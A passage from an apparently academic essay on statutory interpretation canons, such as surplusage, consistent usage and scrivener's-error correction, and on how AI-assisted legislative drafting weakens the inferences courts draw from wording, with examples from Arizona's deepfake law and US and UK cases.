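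The enacted text, in the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2394* (2024), contains at least three pairs that overlap.

| Words in the definition | If the pair expresses one idea | If each term must add something |
|---|---|---|
| "deep generative methods and artificial intelligence techniques" | Someone made the recording with AI | The maker used a deep generative model and also some other AI technique |
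| Intention to "deceive or lead" people into believing the content is authentic | The maker wanted people to take a fake for the real thing | The definition also reaches a maker with no dishonest aim, such as a man who clones his brother's voice to comfort their mother |
| "true and accurate depiction" | Viewers would think the recording genuine | Viewers must think it both genuine and faithful in detail, so a fake that passes for a distorted recording falls outside |

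In these pairs, the canon makes a word joined by "and" an extra condition, which helps the publisher of the recording, just as it helped Nelson. It makes a word joined by "or" an alternative, which helps the person whose voice or face the recording imitates. Another subsection requires courts to construe the law narrowly in favour of open discourse and artistic expression. That rule favours the same reading as the canon for the "and" pairs, but the opposite reading for "deceive or lead".

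The technology pair could matter in a lawsuit over a fake speech made by joining fragments of real recordings, if the program used AI to pick the fragments but no generative model. If either technology is enough, the definition covers the speech, but "deep generative methods" adds nothing, since every such method is an AI technique. If both are required, the definition doesn't cover the speech, but "artificial intelligence techniques" adds nothing, for the same reason. Each term has its own effect only if the law requires a generative model plus a different AI technique, and an ordinary voice clone would then fall outside the definition. A court is unlikely to think the legislature wanted that. The sensible course, which *Marx* supports, is to set the canon aside and decide on other grounds, such as the instruction to read the law narrowly.

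A larger redundancy lies between the definition and the rest of the law. Under the definition, a recording counts only if it would lead reasonable viewers to believe it is real. The person suing must also prove either that the publisher did not reasonably convey that the recording was fake or disputed, or that its being fake would not be obvious to a reasonable person. Any recording that meets the definition automatically meets the second alternative, because a recording that convinces reasonable viewers is not obviously fake. The whole requirement therefore has no effect, and clearly labelling the clip would not help the publisher.

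A court applying the canon can give the requirement an effect by judging the definition by the recording alone, and obviousness by the recording as published, with its label. The requirement's opening words, "at the time of publication", fit this reading. A clearly labelled clip would then escape liability, as someone who wrote a provision about warning viewers presumably intended.

The bill's history suggests that amendments remove large redundancies more readily than small ones. As Kolodin introduced it, the Arizona Legislature's *HB 2394* had two paragraphs on what reasonable viewers would believe, which legislators merged. They left the phrases about technology and about deceiving or leading viewers unchanged, and "true and accurate" survived the merger. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary for members, *HB 2394*, nobody voted against the bill on the floor of either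 chamber. This is only one bill, but it fits Kagan's distinction in *Pulsifer* between a stray phrase, which a legislature may overlook, and a whole provision, which it probably won't.

### Whether padding makes the canon unreliable

If models add more redundant words than people do, an extra word is weaker evidence of an extra meaning. Invented figures can illustrate when this would change a decision. Suppose the words appear 90% of the time when a legislature wants the extra meaning, and AI-assisted drafting doubles the rate at which redundant words appear. The judge starts with a 20% chance that the reading that gives the words an effect is right.

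| Redundant text (all figures invented) | Idle text in human drafts | Idle text in padded drafts | Judge's conclusion, human draft | Judge's conclusion, padded draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled word | 30% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| Phrase or cross-reference | 12% | 24% | 65% | 48% |
| Whole provision | 2% | 4% | 92% | 85% |

In either kind of draft, the judge should reject the extra meaning for a doubled word and accept it for a whole provision. Padding reverses the result only in the middle row. The argument that AI makes the canon unreliable is therefore strongest for phrases and references, which are too long to be a habit of style but short enough for a reviewer to miss.

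Defenders of AI-assisted drafting can reply that people also add words for safety, as drafters told Gluck and Bressman. Leib and Brudney describe a 2017 House debate on cross-border pipelines in which a sponsor did this openly. He accepted an amendment confirming that environmental review still applied, although he thought the bill already preserved it. He called this belts and suspenders, and said that "sometimes we need them to pass legislation". Leib and Brudney want courts to recognise a canon for such cases and, before presuming that each word adds something, to ask whether legislators repeated themselves out of caution or to win support.

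The reply shows that the canon was already weak for doubled words, but not that the two kinds of redundancy are equivalent. The pipeline amendment is evidence that members wanted environmental review to continue, and the record of the debate gives their reasons. A judge can use that evidence to resolve doubts elsewhere in the bill. A phrase that a model added because it usually follows another phrase is not evidence of anyone's concern, and no debate will mention it. Leib and Brudney's advice to look for clues in legislative history works only if somebody discussed the words.

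Another reply is that software could make the canon more reliable by removing redundancy before a vote, as the eagle-eyed editor that Scalia and Garner wanted would do. In the invented figures, reducing the share of drafts with redundant pairs of words from 30% to 5% would raise the judge's estimate that the two words have different meanings from 43% to 82%, so a surviving pair would be good evidence of two meanings.

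The improvement has drawbacks. Sponsors would restore the words they had promised to an interest group, and those words would most mislead a judge who trusted the software. The editing is also a legal decision. On the *Nelson* court's reading, deleting "care" from the Minnesota statute would have changed its meaning. Deleting either half of Arizona's phrase about technology would settle whether the law covers the spliced speech. So a tool that flags the overlap and requires a lawyer to choose is safer than one that deletes words automatically. Judges could also rely on the improvement only for bills that had gone through the process, since older statutes would keep their doublets.

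### Which redundancies still carry information

As a first guide, it is reasonable to give the presumption more weight when a reading would make more text redundant. A single redundant word counts for little. In *Rimini Street v. Oracle* (2019), as summarised by FindLaw, Oracle argued that "full" in "full costs" must entitle it to more than the usual list of costs, and the Court replied that this overstated the significance of surplusage. A redundant subparagraph counts for more, because someone has to give it its own place in a list and decide what it covers.

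AI-assisted drafting makes the length of a redundant provision a weaker guide to what the legislature wanted, because a model can produce a whole section as easily as a doublet. Asked for a complete bill, it may add a section that lets the department issue rules, though another statute already grants that power. Under *Marx*, redundancy between different statutes already counts for less, and a model that has not seen the existing law is likely to produce that kind of redundancy.

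The text's specificity may therefore be a better guide than its length. Subparagraph A in *Pulsifer* sets a limit of 4 points and leaves out points from 1-point offences. Those details make sense only if someone wanted the limit to exclude particular people. Kagan relied on this when she wrote that the subparagraph was "evidently designed to serve a concrete function". A model could invent a number, as ChatGPT did with the 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre. But a committee is more likely to notice a number that affects who goes to prison than a second adjective, and a limit that fits the rest of the sentencing system is unlikely to be there by chance.

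## The presumption that the same word keeps its meaning and a different word changes it

Judges can test whether a word is redundant, but they have no similar test for whether a change of word was needless, because a judge who expects two words to differ in meaning can nearly always find a difference. An accidental shift from "vehicle" to "motor vehicle" therefore looks exactly like a deliberate one.

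Courts presume that a repeated word keeps its meaning (consistent usage) and that a different word has a different meaning (meaningful variation). The Supreme Court drops the first presumption fairly readily when context points to a second meaning, but it seldom attributes a change of word to carelessness. It gives the change more weight when Congress considered both provisions together.

### A change of word

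Courts usually cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Russello v. United States* (1983) for the canon of meaningful variation. Joseph Russello belonged to a ring that burned buildings for insurance money. He arranged a fire at his own office building, and the insurer paid him about $340,000. Under RICO, the federal racketeering statute, a convicted person forfeits "any interest" acquired through racketeering. Russello argued that "interest" meant a stake in a criminal enterprise, not its profits.

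The next paragraph of the statute covers an interest "in" an enterprise that the defendant ran. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for a unanimous Court, reasoned that Congress would have put the same limit in the first paragraph if it had wanted one there. He declined to "ascribe this difference to a simple mistake in draftsmanship". AI-assisted drafting makes that refusal harder to justify, because a mistake is a more likely explanation when nobody chose the words.

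Blackmun relied on the bill's history as well as the contrast in wording. An early version had a single forfeiture provision, limited to interests "in the enterprise". Congress later split it in two and dropped those words from one half. This makes an accident less likely, because someone had to take the words out. Today, however, a staffer might ask a chatbot to split a long provision, and the model might drop a phrase while rearranging the text. The two published versions would then show the same kind of deletion as in *Russello*.

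In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), reproduced on FindLaw, the wording changed within one sentence of the statute. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the Transportation Security Administration had cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas to save on hotels, days after it had briefed marshals on a hijacking plot. The agency fired him. Federal law protects whistleblowers unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". The agency's own regulations prohibited this disclosure, so the question was whether a regulation counts as "law".

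Chief Justice John Roberts held that the word "law" in the whistleblower section does not include regulations. The section uses the longer phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times, once in the same sentence as "law" alone. Roberts wrote that the presumption applied with particular force because the two terms appear so close together and because the longer one is repeated so often. He added that an agency could otherwise escape the whistleblower statute by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The two dissenters accepted his reading of "law" and disagreed on another point.

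If a model had drafted the whole section in one conversation, repeated use of a phrase would also be good evidence that a sudden switch to a shorter form was a choice, because a random slip would be unlikely. But if a staffer had pasted in the exception from a separate conversation, the nine uses elsewhere would be no evidence about the tenth. The strength of the inference depends on whether the same drafter wrote both phrases, which a judge can't tell from the text.

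### A repeated word

In *Gustafson v. Alloyd Co.* (1995), the Court gave "prospectus" one meaning throughout the Securities Act of 1933. Three shareholders had sold a packaging company under a private contract, and its earnings turned out lower than the parties had estimated. The sellers paid the $815,000 adjustment the contract required, but the buyers wanted to undo the purchase. Section 12 of the Act gives buyers that right if the seller made a material misstatement "by means of a prospectus". The buyers argued that the contract was a prospectus because the Act defines the term to include any written "communication" that offers a security for sale.

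Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, started instead from section 10, which requires a prospectus to contain the information in a registration statement. Companies generally file that statement only when they offer shares to the public. A private contract need not contain that information, so it is not a prospectus under section 10. Kennedy concluded that it could not be one under section 12 either, because the word must mean the same thing in both sections.

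Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with three colleagues, thought the Act used the word in two senses. He illustrated this with an invented statute, much like the parks bill, that defines "car" to include motorcycles, trucks and trailers. One section requires every car to have seatbelts, and another lets buyers sue over misrepresentations in the sale of a car. The seatbelt section can sensibly cover only ordinary cars. Thomas argued that, on the majority's reasoning, the buyer of a motorcycle could not sue, although the definition plainly includes motorcycles.

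A model could easily write Thomas's statute. If someone asked it to draft the seatbelt section without showing it the definition, it would probably use "car" in the ordinary sense, as the models in Wu and Xiao's tests tended to do with redefined words. A court that followed *Gustafson* might apply this accidental narrow meaning to the section on misrepresentation.

Nine years later the Court allowed one word to have different meanings in the same statute. In *General Dynamics Land Systems, Inc. v. Cline* (2004), an employer and a union had agreed to end health insurance for future retirees, except for workers who were already 50. Workers in their forties sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over from discrimination "because of" their age. Writing for six justices, Justice David Souter concluded that "age" in that phrase means old age, so the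 Act does not forbid favouring older workers over younger ones.

The workers pointed to another section, which gives employers a defence when age is a genuine qualification for the job. "Age" cannot mean old age there, because on Souter's reading employers may already prefer older workers and need no defence for it. Souter agreed, but held that the word has different meanings in the two places. The presumption "relents", he wrote, when people commonly use a word in several senses and switch between them without confusing anyone. His examples were age as shown by a driver's licence and age that has left a man a shut-in. He also quoted a 1933 article in which the legal scholar Walter Wheeler Cook said that the tendency to give a word the same scope in every rule has "all the tenacity of original sin".

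Souter's test works equally well for AI-written text. A model that learned from ordinary prose will switch between the senses of "age" as people do, and readers will understand. AI-assisted drafting therefore does little to weaken the presumption of consistent usage for everyday words with familiar senses. Defined terms are a harder case, because the definition leads readers to expect one meaning.

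The Court nonetheless let the meaning of a defined term vary in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014). In 2007 it had held that the Clean Air Act's definition of "air pollutant" includes greenhouse gases. The Act requires permits for any site that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", and even fairly small businesses emit that much carbon dioxide. The agency estimated that applying the 2007 definition to these permits would raise applications for construction permits from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the number of sites needing an operating permit from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million.

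Justice Scalia, writing for five justices on this point, held that the permit provisions used the term more narrowly than the statute defines it. The agency had read the term narrowly for decades, and Scalia thought it obvious that Congress had not wanted to require elaborate permits for plants that emit steam. He regretted Congress's "profligate use" of the term, but held that the presumption yields to context even when the statute defines the term.

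Kennedy insisted on consistency in *Gustafson* and Scalia gave it up in *Utility Air*, yet both read the law more narrowly than its definition suggested. Kennedy was reluctant to find that Congress had created "vast additional liabilities", and Scalia would not accept an enormous expansion of an agency's power without clear words from Congress. Two cases do not prove a pattern, but they suggest that how firmly the Court holds a word to one meaning depends on the consequences of doing so. A misused definition that brought six million sites under a law would therefore get attention, but one that doubled the reach of a parking fine might not.

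### Provisions that Congress considered together

In *Russello* and *MacLean*, ordinary meaning or purpose supported the same result as the change of wording, but *Lindh v. Murphy* (1997) rested almost entirely on the contrast in wording. Aaron Lindh, convicted of murder in Wisconsin, had asked the federal courts for habeas corpus, a review of whether his imprisonment was lawful. While his appeal was pending, Congress passed a 1996 Act that made such relief harder to obtain. The Act amended chapter 153 of the federal judicial code, which covers prisoners generally, and created a new chapter 154 for death penalty cases. It included a clause applying chapter 154 to pending cases but no such clause for chapter 153.

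Souter, for five justices, inferred that the changes to chapter 153 applied only to new cases, so they did not apply to Lindh. He said the inference would fail if the two chapters had developed separately and Congress had joined them at the last minute, because one drafter might have thought of pending cases while nobody considered them for the other chapter. The chapters may have begun in different Houses, but the record showed that Senator Bob Dole's amendment of May 25, 1995 added the clause after a single Senate bill had combined them. Congress must therefore have had both chapters in mind, and Souter wrote that inferences from a contrast are strongest in those circumstances.

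Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with three colleagues, thought the Court had relied too heavily on one inference. Chapter 154 applied only in states that met certain conditions, so Congress might have feared that courts would not apply it to pending cases unless told to. Or members might have been unsure which parts of chapter 153 should apply to those cases and left the question to the courts. He added that if Congress had wanted to exclude pending cases, the simplest way was to say so. Souter could not explain one cross-reference in chapter 154, and conceded that the Act was "not a silk purse".

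The Court applied the limit in *Gomez-Perez v. Potter* (2008). Myrna Gómez-Pérez, a postal worker, alleged that her supervisors had retaliated after she complained of age discrimination. The age discrimination Act expressly forbids retaliation by private employers, but its section on federal employees bans only "discrimination based on age". Justice Samuel Alito, writing for six justices, held that the federal section also covers retaliation. He cited *Lindh* and gave the contrast little weight, because Congress had passed the private-sector provision in 1967 and the federal one in 1974, and had modelled the later text on a different statute. Roberts, dissenting, thought the omission made sense because civil service rules already dealt with reprisals against federal workers.

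The inference that different wording changes the meaning can also be stronger when Congress enacts the provisions at the same time. In *Bates v. United States* (1997), Congress had enacted two provisions on the misuse of student aid together, and only one mentioned an intent to defraud. The Court refused to read that requirement into the other.

This approach can handle much of the AI-written text that offices add to older Acts. If an office uses a chatbot to amend a 1967 statute, a later court is in the same position as the Court in *Gomez-Perez*. Because the date of each provision is public, the judge can give less weight to the difference in wording without knowing anything about chatbots.

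The approach in *Lindh* works less well when passages are spliced together before a bill is introduced. Souter could find when the two chapters were joined because it happened on the Senate's record. If a staffer joins two chatbot answers in a document on an office computer, the record shows a single bill from the first day. A court following *Lindh* would then give the difference in wording its greatest weight, even though nobody had compared the two passages. Members would have had the whole text before them when they voted, but Souter's argument rested on the fact that whoever added the clause already had both chapters in view.

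Definitions create a different problem, because a new section placed in an older Act normally falls under that Act's definitions, whenever Congress adds it. Suppose the Act defines "employee" to include contractors, and a model that has not seen the definition writes a section requiring "employees" to wear a uniform. The section now covers contractors. A judge cannot discount this as a weak presumption, because the definition applies by its own terms. Under *Utility Air*, a judge can depart from the definition only if the result clashes with the rest of the statute. The invented figures for the parks bill suggested that splicing makes a changed word less trustworthy than a repeated one, but the reverse may be true for amendments to an Act with many definitions.

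### Comparing one Act with another

The whole-code rule applies the same reasoning across different statutes. The Court was wary of it in *Russello*. Russello had pointed out that a drug statute, passed by the same Congress in the same month as RICO, expressly required the forfeiture of "profits". Blackmun answered that the wording of one statute "usually sheds little light" on different wording in another.

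In *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey* (1991), the Court compared wording across different statutes. The hospital had won a civil rights suit against Pennsylvania officials over payments for treating poor patients. A 1976 law let the court award the winner "a reasonable attorney's fee", and the hospital wanted this to include more than $100,000 it had spent on experts. Scalia, writing for six justices, counted at least 34 statutes that shift both attorney's fees and expert witness fees to the losing side and mention each separately. He reasoned that if "attorney's fee" already included experts' fees, the separate mentions would be redundant, so the hospital could not recover what it had spent on experts.

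Hardly anyone believes that the drafters of the 1976 law checked 34 other statutes, some of which came later. Few of Gluck and Bressman's respondents thought that drafters aim for such consistency across unrelated statutes. Scalia did not claim otherwise, but wrote that the Court's role was "to make sense rather than nonsense out of the *corpus juris*", the whole body of law. That fits a definition of textualism that the Congressional Research Service quotes, under which judges read a text alongside the rest of the law.

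AI authorship does not refute this justification, which does not depend on what any drafter knew. A judge can still prefer the interpretation that fits other statutes, even if a model wrote the phrase, but cannot then claim to be finding out what the legislature decided. Congress may reject that interpretation, as *Casey* shows. Eight months after the decision, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which let courts include expert fees in the attorney's fee for employment discrimination and certain other claims.

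The override is weaker evidence against Scalia than it first appears. The Court noted in *Russello* that a later Congress's views are a "hazardous basis" for inferring what an earlier one intended. The amendment also left out claims under the general statute for suing state officials, the kind the hospital had brought, so the same section now mentions expert fees for some claims but not others.

In *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019) the comparison had firmer support. SCOTUSblog's *Notice and comment under the Medicare Act*, by Abbe Gluck, who also surveyed congressional drafters, and Anne Joseph O'Connell, describes the decision. The health department had changed a formula for paying hospitals that treat many poor patients, with more than $3 billion at stake, without first inviting public comment. The Medicare Act requires comment on changes to a "substantive legal standard". The government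 said this meant the same as "substantive rule" in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency rulemaking, which does not require comment on rules that merely interpret a statute.

Justice Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, rejected the equation. He noted that the phrase "substantive legal standard" appears nowhere else in the US Code, and that Congress had incorporated one of the general Act's exemptions by cross-reference but not the one for interpretive rules. Justice Stephen Breyer, the only dissenter, read the legislative history as showing that Congress wanted to copy the general Act's scheme, and he feared that the majority's reading would obstruct the running of Medicare.

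The cross-reference is evidence that the drafter was looking at the other statute. There was no comparable evidence for most of the 34 statutes in *Casey*. In an AI-drafted bill, however, a cross-reference is weaker evidence, since a model can cite an Act that neither it nor the staffer has consulted. Breyer's account also becomes more plausible for such a bill. A model asked to restate "substantive rule" in fresh words could easily produce "substantive legal standard" without anyone intending a change in meaning, and the phrase would then be rare because it was a paraphrase.

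### Borrowed phrases

Courts sometimes use other law to interpret a phrase instead of drawing a contrast. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them for $84. He said he thought the government had abandoned them. Federal law punished anyone who "embezzles, steals, purloins, or knowingly converts" government property, and the trial judge would not let him argue that he lacked criminal intent.

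Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, reversed the conviction. Theft had required a guilty mind for centuries, and a legislature that borrows such a term "presumably knows and adopts the cluster of ideas" attached to it. Congress's silence about intent in part of the statute therefore did not mean that it had dropped the requirement.

*Lorillard v. Pons* (1978) applied a similar idea to modern legislation. Judy Pons sued her employer for age discrimination and asked for a jury. The age discrimination Act did not mention juries, but it adopted the "powers, remedies, and procedures" of an earlier Act on wages, under which courts had consistently allowed jury trials. Justice Thurgood Marshall held that Congress had presumably known this and wanted the same. He had good evidence that Congress knew the wages Act, because it had departed from that Act on particular points, such as by omitting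 its criminal penalties.

A model can reproduce a phrase with a long legal history without anyone in the sponsor's office recognising it. Suppose a council asks a chatbot for an ordinance against taking furniture from the city's recycling depot, and the model writes that no one may "steal, purloin or knowingly convert" depot property. A man then takes a sofa that he honestly thought was free for anyone. The council may have wanted a simple rule under which his belief would not matter, as with a parking fine, but he has a defence if the court follows *Morissette*.

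Marshall's reasoning in *Lorillard* does not support that result, because nobody on the council knew the words' legal meaning, but another justification might. Justice Felix Frankfurter said in a 1947 lecture that a word "obviously transplanted" from another legal source "brings the old soil with it". If the transplant is obvious, lawyers will rely on the old cases when they advise clients, and a court that ignores those cases defeats reasonable expectations. Almost any lawyer would expect "steal" to have its settled meaning, so the man with the sofa should have his defence whoever wrote the ordinance.

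The argument fails for an obscure phrase. Suppose the model's wording matches a statute from another state, which one appeals court there interpreted in an unusual way. American courts often presume that a legislature that copies another state's statute also adopts its settled interpretation. A lawyer who found the match in a database would argue that the council had adopted the unusual reading. But the drafter did not know of the case and ordinary readers would not have expected it to apply, so neither knowledge nor notice justifies applying its interpretation. A verbatim match was once good evidence of deliberate copying, but it is much weaker evidence when a model may have reproduced the words from its training.

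The reason a model produced a phrase is sometimes relevant to the phrase's meaning. A model learns "knowingly converts" from texts about theft, so it is most likely to write the phrase when the request also concerns theft. The phrase will therefore probably fit the sponsor's subject roughly, but that does not make it likely that the sponsor wanted every rule that courts have attached to it, such as the defence in *Morissette*.

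### The parks bill under three drafting histories

Section 1 of the parks bill bans any "vehicle" after dark, section 2 fines people who leave a "motor vehicle" overnight, and section 3 lets the department remove a "vehicle". How the bill applies to a cyclist should depend on how its wording was drafted.

Suppose that one lawyer in the city's drafting office wrote all three sections and followed the manual's advice to repeat a word until the meaning changes. The word "motor" then sets a limit, and a plausible reason is that cars left overnight fill the parking spaces and a locked bicycle does not. The likelihood ratio was high for this drafting history. The cyclist has probably broken section 1, and if "vehicle" keeps its meaning, the department can take her bicycle under section 3. She could argue, as in *Cline*, that "vehicle" has both a broad and a narrow everyday sense. But sections 1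 and 3 both deal with vehicles in the park after dark, so the context gives no reason to read the word differently in each.

Now suppose that the parks committee wrote sections 1 and 3, the finance committee wrote section 2, and the council joined the texts on the last evening of its session. Souter said the inference might fail in this situation. The finance committee may have written "motor vehicle" simply because its other parking rules use that term, so the contrast is weak evidence of a different meaning. Consistent usage still connects sections 1 and 3, since one committee wrote both. If that committee complained only of engine noise in its report, the cyclist should win under both sections. But if a member had moved to insert "motor" after the council joined the texts, the case would resemble *Lindh*, and the inference against her would be strong again.

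In the last history, sections 1 and 3 have been law since 1988, and in 2026 a council member asks a chatbot for a rule on overnight parking and inserts the answer as section 2. Because the sections were enacted 38 years apart, a judge who follows *Gomez-Perez* has good reason to discount the contrast in wording. If a court had held in 1995 that section 1 does not cover bicycles, the new section should not disturb that ruling. The majority in *Koons Buick* likewise declined to infer from a later clause that Congress had changed a settled reading.

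The cyclist is fairly safe, but section 2 may apply to someone else. State traffic codes define "motor vehicle", and the definitions differ. If this state's definition includes electric bicycles, a lawyer for the city could argue that section 2 borrows it and seek $100 from a man who left his electric bicycle locked to a railing overnight. The council member was thinking of cars, and the model had no instructions about electric bicycles. A judge who knew this might prefer the everyday meaning, since few people would call an electric bicycle a motor vehicle, but a judge who knew only the text would probably look up the traffic code, as would any lawyer advising the man.

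The cyclist could also easily lose the protection that the dates give. Suppose the council member had asked the chatbot to modernise the whole chapter, and the council had repealed the old sections and passed all three again in 2026. The record would show one bill passed on one day. The cyclist would then face the same inference as if a careful lawyer had chosen every word, unless the council had declared that it intended no change in meaning, as legislatures often do when they reorganise old law.

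## Drafting mistakes that courts will and will not correct

A judge who suspects that "motor" got into the parks bill by accident can give the word less weight. Occasionally a court goes further and corrects a scrivener's error, a clerical or drafting mistake in an enacted text, by reading the statute as if it contained different words.

American courts correct drafting mistakes sparingly. Justice Scalia set the usual threshold, quoted by the legal blog Peninsula Law (2007): "the meaning genuinely intended but inadequately expressed must be absolutely clear". He warned that otherwise judges might be rewriting the statute.

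### Mistakes that courts corrected

*U.S. National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents* (1993, text on FindLaw) involved misplaced quotation marks in a statute. A 1916 Act let national banks in towns of up to 5,000 people sell insurance. In 1986 a federal regulator allowed a Portland bank to sell it nationwide through a branch in Banks, Oregon, which had 489 inhabitants. Insurance agents' associations sued.

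The 1916 Act amended section 5202 of an older collection of statutes to "read as follows". The quotation mark that opened after those words closed only several paragraphs later, after the insurance provision. By the ordinary rules of punctuation, this made the provision part of section 5202, which limited banks' debts. Congress replaced section 5202 in 1918 and left the provision out, which seemed to repeal it. The editors of the US Code dropped the provision in 1952, but Congress amended it in 1982 as if it were still law.

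Justice Souter, for a unanimous Court, held that the quotation marks were a mistake and the provision was still in force. The Act's title mentioned only the Federal Reserve Act. The paragraph before the insurance provision, inside the same quotation marks, referred to powers under "this Act", which had to mean the Federal Reserve Act. Souter supported that reading with the presumption of consistent usage, because the phrase could mean nothing else elsewhere in the text. A canon about wording thus helped to prove a drafting mistake, but such proof is weaker when the surrounding text uses terms inconsistently.

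The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 let a party apply to appeal certain orders on whether a class action belongs in state or federal court, provided it applied "not less than 7 days" after the order. Read literally, this made any application in the first week too early and set no final date, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, noted in a 2005 case. In *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Laidlaw* (2006), the same court read "less" as "more". The application in that case had come 43 days after the order, so the correction made it late.

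Judge Jay Bybee dissented when his court refused to rehear the case. According to CAFA Law Blog's *Down Goes Frazier*, he called the provision "fully grammatical" and objected that the panel had relied on a Senate report filed eighteen days after the Senate passed the bill. The legal blogger Bexis (2008) counted five federal appeals courts that had read "less" as "more" by the summer of 2008. The Seventh Circuit then refused to do so, and CAFA Law Blog's *The 7th Circuit Refuses to Follow Animal Farm* reports that the court noted Congress had passed no correction. In 2009 Congress changed the phrase to "not more than 10 days", confirming the five courts' reading.

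### Mistakes that courts left in place

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Locke* (1985) also concerned a deadline. Owners of mining claims on federal land had to file a notice each year "prior to December 31". Four people with ten gravel claims near Ely, Nevada, worth several million dollars, filed on December 31, 1980. They said a government employee had told them this was in time, and an official pamphlet from 1978 had made the same mistake. The government declared the claims abandoned. A 1955 law barred new claims to that kind of mineral, so the owners could not stake them again.

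Congress very probably meant the end of the year. But Justice Marshall, writing for the majority, held that courts should generally read filing deadlines literally, because almost any date would serve their purpose equally well. He wrote that looking for the date Congress really wanted would be to "set sail on an aimless journey". Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that the same section required an affidavit "on a detailed report", where "on" was plainly a slip for "or". He thought this error should make the Court hesitate to follow the rest of the section literally.

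In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), the drafting mistake was visible in the statute's text. Bankruptcy law had let courts award payment to a trustee, an examiner, a professional person employed under section 327, "or to the debtor's attorney", until Congress deleted those last five words in 1994. The U.S. Supreme Court's syllabus shows that the deletion left the list without its "or", while a later phrase still mentioned payment for the work of an "attorney" who was no longer in the list. A debtor's lawyer argued that Congress had deleted too much by mistake. The Court found the text "awkward and ungrammatical" but clear enough, the American Bankruptcy Institute reports, and refused to restore the words.

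Stevens (2004) agreed with the result in *Lamie v. United States Trustee* but not with the method. He thought the Court was obliged to consult the legislative history because a leading treatise had plausibly concluded that the deletion was unintended.

Grammar therefore doesn't decide these cases. The court in *Laidlaw* changed a grammatical sentence, while the Court in *Lamie* left an ungrammatical one alone. The stronger difference is whether the rule could work as printed. An appeal period that starts after a week and never ends is hard to explain as a choice, and it has only one obvious correction. A deadline of December 30 is odd but workable, and so is a rule that the bankrupt's estate pays only lawyers whom the court has approved.

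### *King v. Burwell*

In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court came close to correcting a drafting mistake, though it did not call it one. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave people tax credits towards health insurance bought on an online marketplace, or exchange, "established by the State". Many states declined to set one up, so the federal government did it for them, and the tax authority allowed the credits on those exchanges too. Adler and Cannon's *King v. Burwell and the Triumph of Selective Contextualism* sets out the challengers' argument that the Act expressly authorised credits only on the states' own exchanges.

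Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, upheld the credits. He conceded that his was not the most natural reading of the phrase, but reasoned that the rest of the Act assumed credits would be available everywhere, and that without them insurance markets in the affected states would probably collapse. He noted that the Act contained "more than a few examples of inartful drafting", including three sections numbered 1563. Because of this poor drafting, he gave little weight to the surplusage argument that his reading made "by the State" redundant. Justice Scalia wrote in dissent that the Court had no general power to rescue Congress from its drafting errors.

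In *The Scrivener's Error*, Doerfler (2016) thinks the phrase was probably a mistake, but not an "absolutely clear" one, and that the challenge failed only because six justices accepted an implausible argument about the text. His larger criticism is that the threshold only keeps courts from correcting something that was not a mistake, when a court also misreads the law by enforcing a mistake as if Congress had meant it.

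A judge who thinks wrongly correcting a statute is as bad as wrongly refusing to correct it should correct the text whenever a mistake is more likely than not. A judge who waits for 95% certainty is acting as if a wrong correction were 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal (95 ÷ 5). There may be reasons for that, such as letting people rely on the printed law, but defenders of the threshold have to supply them.

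### The British test

In *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v. First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, openly added words to a statute. One defendant in a lawsuit over a lost cargo of nickel asked the English court to halt the case so that arbitrators in the Netherlands could decide it. The judge refused, and the defendant wanted to appeal. But the Arbitration Act 1996 had amended an older Act to bar appeals "from any decision of the High Court under that Part", meaning Part I of the 1996 Act, except as Part I itself provided. Part I's section on halting lawsuits did not mention appeals, so on a literal reading the defendant could not appeal.

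Lord Nicholls held that the drafter had made a mistake. The 1996 Act restricted appeals expressly, section by section. Read literally, one of its 62 paragraphs of supposedly consequential amendments would have abolished all appeals wherever a section did not mention them, which none of the official reports that led to the Act had proposed. Lord Nicholls therefore read the bar on appeals as covering only decisions "under a section in that Part which provides for an appeal".

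Before a court adds, omits or substitutes words, he said, it must be "abundantly sure" of three things:

1. the intended purpose of the provision;
2. that the drafter and Parliament failed, by inadvertence, to give effect to that purpose; and
3. the substance of what Parliament would have enacted if somebody had noticed the error, though not necessarily the exact words.

Even then, a court may decline to correct the mistake if the change is too big or too much at odds with the statute's language, or if the subject calls for strict reading, as criminal law does.

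Lord Nicholls's test demands at least as much certainty as Scalia's, but it does not require the mistake to look like a typing slip. Lord Nicholls also drew on the official reports, whereas Souter declined to consider legislative history in the Oregon case. He relied on skilful drafting elsewhere in the Act, inferring a slip in one paragraph because the other sections followed a pattern.

### Who the scrivener is

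When a chatbot makes the mistake, it matters why courts correct some people's errors and not others'. *The Staffer's Error Doctrine* (Cross, 2019) takes the traditional explanation from Scalia and Garner, which is that judges blamed bad punctuation on a clerk or printer rather than on the legislators. Many legislators only heard bills read aloud, so they could not have noticed a comma. On this theory, courts may repair the parts of a statute that elected members neither write nor check.

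Cross, who drafted federal statutes for six years, argues that those parts now include nearly all of the text. The congressional staffers he interviewed described briefing members through short memos, sometimes under a "one-page rule", or with a voting recommendation on a notecard. Members approve a bill's purpose and leave the wording to staff. So he proposes that courts look for staff errors in three steps:

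1. Identify the statute's main policy goals.
2. Ask whether the disputed text, applied as written, would sabotage those goals.
3. If so, decide whether the court has probably misunderstood the goals or a staffer has probably made a mistake.

An anomaly alone would not be enough at the second step, because members let staff settle details and strike small compromises. Cross thinks *King* passes all three steps. Investigations after the Act passed supported the view that staff had made a mistake, and former senator Jeff Bingaman said the words had "escaped everyone's attention".

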